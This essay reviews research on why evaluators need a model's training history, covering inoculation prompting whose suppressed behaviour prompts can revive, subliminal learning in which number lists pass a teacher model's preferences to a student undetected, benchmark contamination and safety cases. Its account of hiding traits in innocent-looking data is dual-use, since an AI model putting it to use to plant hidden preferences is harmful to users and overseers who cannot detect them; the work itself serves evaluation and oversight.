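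An evaluator would want to know the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can bring the unwanted behaviour back, as can harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports much the same for a version of the method used earlier in training, though the effects varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived the behaviour most strongly when they put the network in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording did. An evaluator could use it to search for dangerous prompts, but would first have to know the inoculation prompt.

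This is a practical problem because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. In that training, unlike in most of their experiments, the model probably learns from its own outputs, including written reasoning. These differences reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The training also relies on rewards, which Tan and colleagues didn't test. So the risk for production models may be smaller, but an outsider who doesn't know the prompts has little chance of measuring it.

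### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Sometimes training data looks innocent, but its effect depends on which model wrote it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated one of the experiments in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. They trained a control student on lists from a teacher that had not been told it loved an animal. When asked for their favourite animal, students often named the one their teacher had been told it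 loved.

The effects varied widely. One of the largest appeared when van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, and one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect. Tan and colleagues got a moderate effect with GPT-4.1, which went from naming owls about 10% of the time to 25%.

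Examining the numbers may not reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists by a teacher with a preference from control lists, and it achieved an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that some of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher did. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in small models called Pythia, but only 5–36% in another family, OLMo.

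The relationship between teacher and student also matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both must start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues found exceptions, but the effect was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points.

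Tang and colleagues also compared teachers that had learned to favour bears from different documents. When the statements about bears came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher preferred bears about as strongly but passed on much less of the preference. A test of the teachers' preferences wouldn't have revealed this difference. The difference must lie somewhere in their weights, so the result is consistent with screening off. But test results capture only part of the present state, and here the training documents contained information that the test results lacked.

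A developer who wants to rule out traits inherited from other models therefore needs a record of which models wrote the training data. Such a record may be impossible to compile for text from the web, where people publish models' output without labelling it.

### Test questions seen in training

Even an evaluator who relies entirely on outcomes needs to know something about the model's history, because the test questions have to be new to the model and the score alone doesn't show whether they were.

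Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 programming problems. The first had seen none of them. The second had seen 60, and it solved 56 of those but only 24 of the 40 that were new to it. On another 100 new problems, we should expect the first model to solve about 80 and the second about 60.

Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench programming tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If a test rejects most correct solutions, a model that saw the accepted one in training has an unfair advantage over a model that works out its own.

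Evaluators can avoid questions the model saw in training by writing new ones after training ends. They still have to know when it ended, and new questions that closely resemble old ones may not help much. If a developer can say which questions the model saw, evaluators can score the others separately.

### Good practice and good products

Evidence about a system's past can also concern the people who built it. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write *training stories*, which have two parts. The training goal describes how the finished model should work, not just what it should achieve. The training rationale explains why the planned training would produce that model rather than another that scores equally well.

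The Covid x-ray networks show how this could help. Their developers presumably wanted a network that recognises signs of disease in the lungs. To write a rationale, they would have had to explain why training would favour that over recognising which collection an image came from. Since the positive and negative images came from different collections, nobody could have done so convincingly, and the developers might have noticed the problem before training.

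A convincing explanation of how training affects a model can still be wrong. Training on insecure code can affect more than the model's code, though before 2025 a developer could have argued otherwise in good faith. Giving such data a stated purpose only partly makes it harmless, though it would have been reasonable to think it did so fully when the educational version produced no misalignment on the standard questions.

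Aviation relies heavily on evidence about development. DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must, for example, trace code back to written requirements and check that their tests cover it thoroughly. The standard doesn't require them to demonstrate a particular failure rate, because no feasible amount of testing could show that software fails as rarely as airliners need.

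Critics object that following good practice is weak evidence of a good product, because a careful team can still misunderstand what the software has to do. Skipping good practice may be stronger evidence of a faulty one. Suppose half of all products are sound, and that teams follow good practice for 90% of sound products and 60% of faulty ones. The chance that a product is sound then rises from 50% to only 60% if its team followed good practice, but falls to 20% if the team didn't.

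The complaint is more serious for AI. An engineer can ask why a line of code is there, but nobody chose the individual weights of a language model, so there is no comparable decision to trace. The same procedure can also produce quite different models. This happened in three Greek-language training runs that differed only in their random seed, and a certificate for the procedure would have covered all three.

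### The analogy with drugs

Doctors often prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, and the philosopher Alex John London has suggested that we could learn to rely on opaque AI systems in a similar way. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops this idea. It points out that drug development produces both a molecule and information about the dose, the patients who benefit, the other treatments they need and the results to expect. Doctors use this information to judge whether the drug will work for a particular patient.

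Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to produce a similar package. It would explain what the system is for and describe the conditions under which they built it, including the data, the hardware and the intended users. It would also report performance, with separate figures for important subgroups and reasons for the choice of measures. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish between reasons to think that a system works where its developers tested it and reasons to think that it will work elsewhere, and a hospital needs both.

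One example is a 2020 study by Poore and colleagues, who reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbes in tissue samples with 95–100% accuracy. They classified 7.2% of the DNA fragments in their cancer data as non-human, partly because the fragments didn't match a standard human genome. But cancer DNA is heavily mutated, and databases of microbial DNA contain many mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes the model relied on were species that nobody had reported in humans. In 2023, Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the results were invalid.

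Knowing where the data came from gave scientists a good reason to doubt an impressive score. But according to Ratti and Zuchowski, the contamination of these databases was already well known. Documentation is useful only if someone with the right knowledge reads it and is free to challenge the result.

The analogy also supports testing outcomes at least as much as it supports looking at history. A drug that chemists discovered by accident can pass the same trials as one they designed. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft by Ratti and Zuchowski, describes a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the staff. A hospital with similar patients could rely on that result without knowing how the system was trained.

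Drug regulators care how factories make a drug because patients won't take the same pills that people took in the trial, so regulators have to know that later batches will match. This is easier with copies of a model, since they all have the same weights. But if the supplier retrains the model, the new version is more like a batch from a factory that has changed its recipe, and the hospital needs to know what changed.

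### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine test results, inspection and development history, with an explanation of how each supports the conclusion. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar "reliability case", a written argument that defines failure, describes the conditions in which people will use the system, and presents the evidence. That evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, so the argument must also specify what would trigger a new review.

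In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training (the training of the most capable models) continues. The finished model doesn't exist at that point, so developers can't test it. They would have to rely on tests of earlier versions, the safeguards around the training, and reasons to expect the planned data and rewards to produce a certain kind of model. Evidence about the process is therefore unavoidable, but the experiments on insecure code and number lists suggest that predictions about the result of training deserve only modest confidence. It would be safer to make the case in stages, with tests of the partly trained model before each stage, and to assume in the meantime that the model may turn out worse than planned.

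### Who can check a private history?

Usually only the developer knows what went into a model, and the developer wants to sell it. Suppose half of all models have harmful examples in their training data. Developers whose data is clean say so 95% of the time, but developers whose data isn't clean also say it is 80% of the time, through dishonesty or because they don't know. A developer's statement that its data is clean then raises the chance of clean data from 50% to only 54%. If inspectors checked the data before anyone could make the statement, and only 20% of the datasets with harmful examples got past them, the chance would be 83%.

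A developer's admissions about training are more credible than its favourable claims, because it has little reason to invent them. If a developer discloses that 5% of its training data was insecure code, an evaluator can usually believe it and design tests around it. However, developers who disclose more will face tougher tests, which gives them a reason to disclose less. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same disclosures from every developer.

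Inspectors could search the data and training logs at the developer's offices without taking copies away. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each dataset when training begins. This would reveal any later change to the files, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had listed every file. To check the developer's account of how it trained a model, inspectors could train a smaller model by the same method and see whether it behaves the same way. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, since small and large models often respond differently to the same data.

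None of this would uncover facts the developer doesn't know. Inspectors could confirm that a file of number lists is the one the developer used and still be unable to tell which model wrote it. But they could ask the developer for the system prompts, the data sources and the names of any models that helped produce the data, and then write test prompts that resemble what they find. If the developer refuses, evaluators can still test the model, but they should report that they chose their prompts without knowing what was in its training data.
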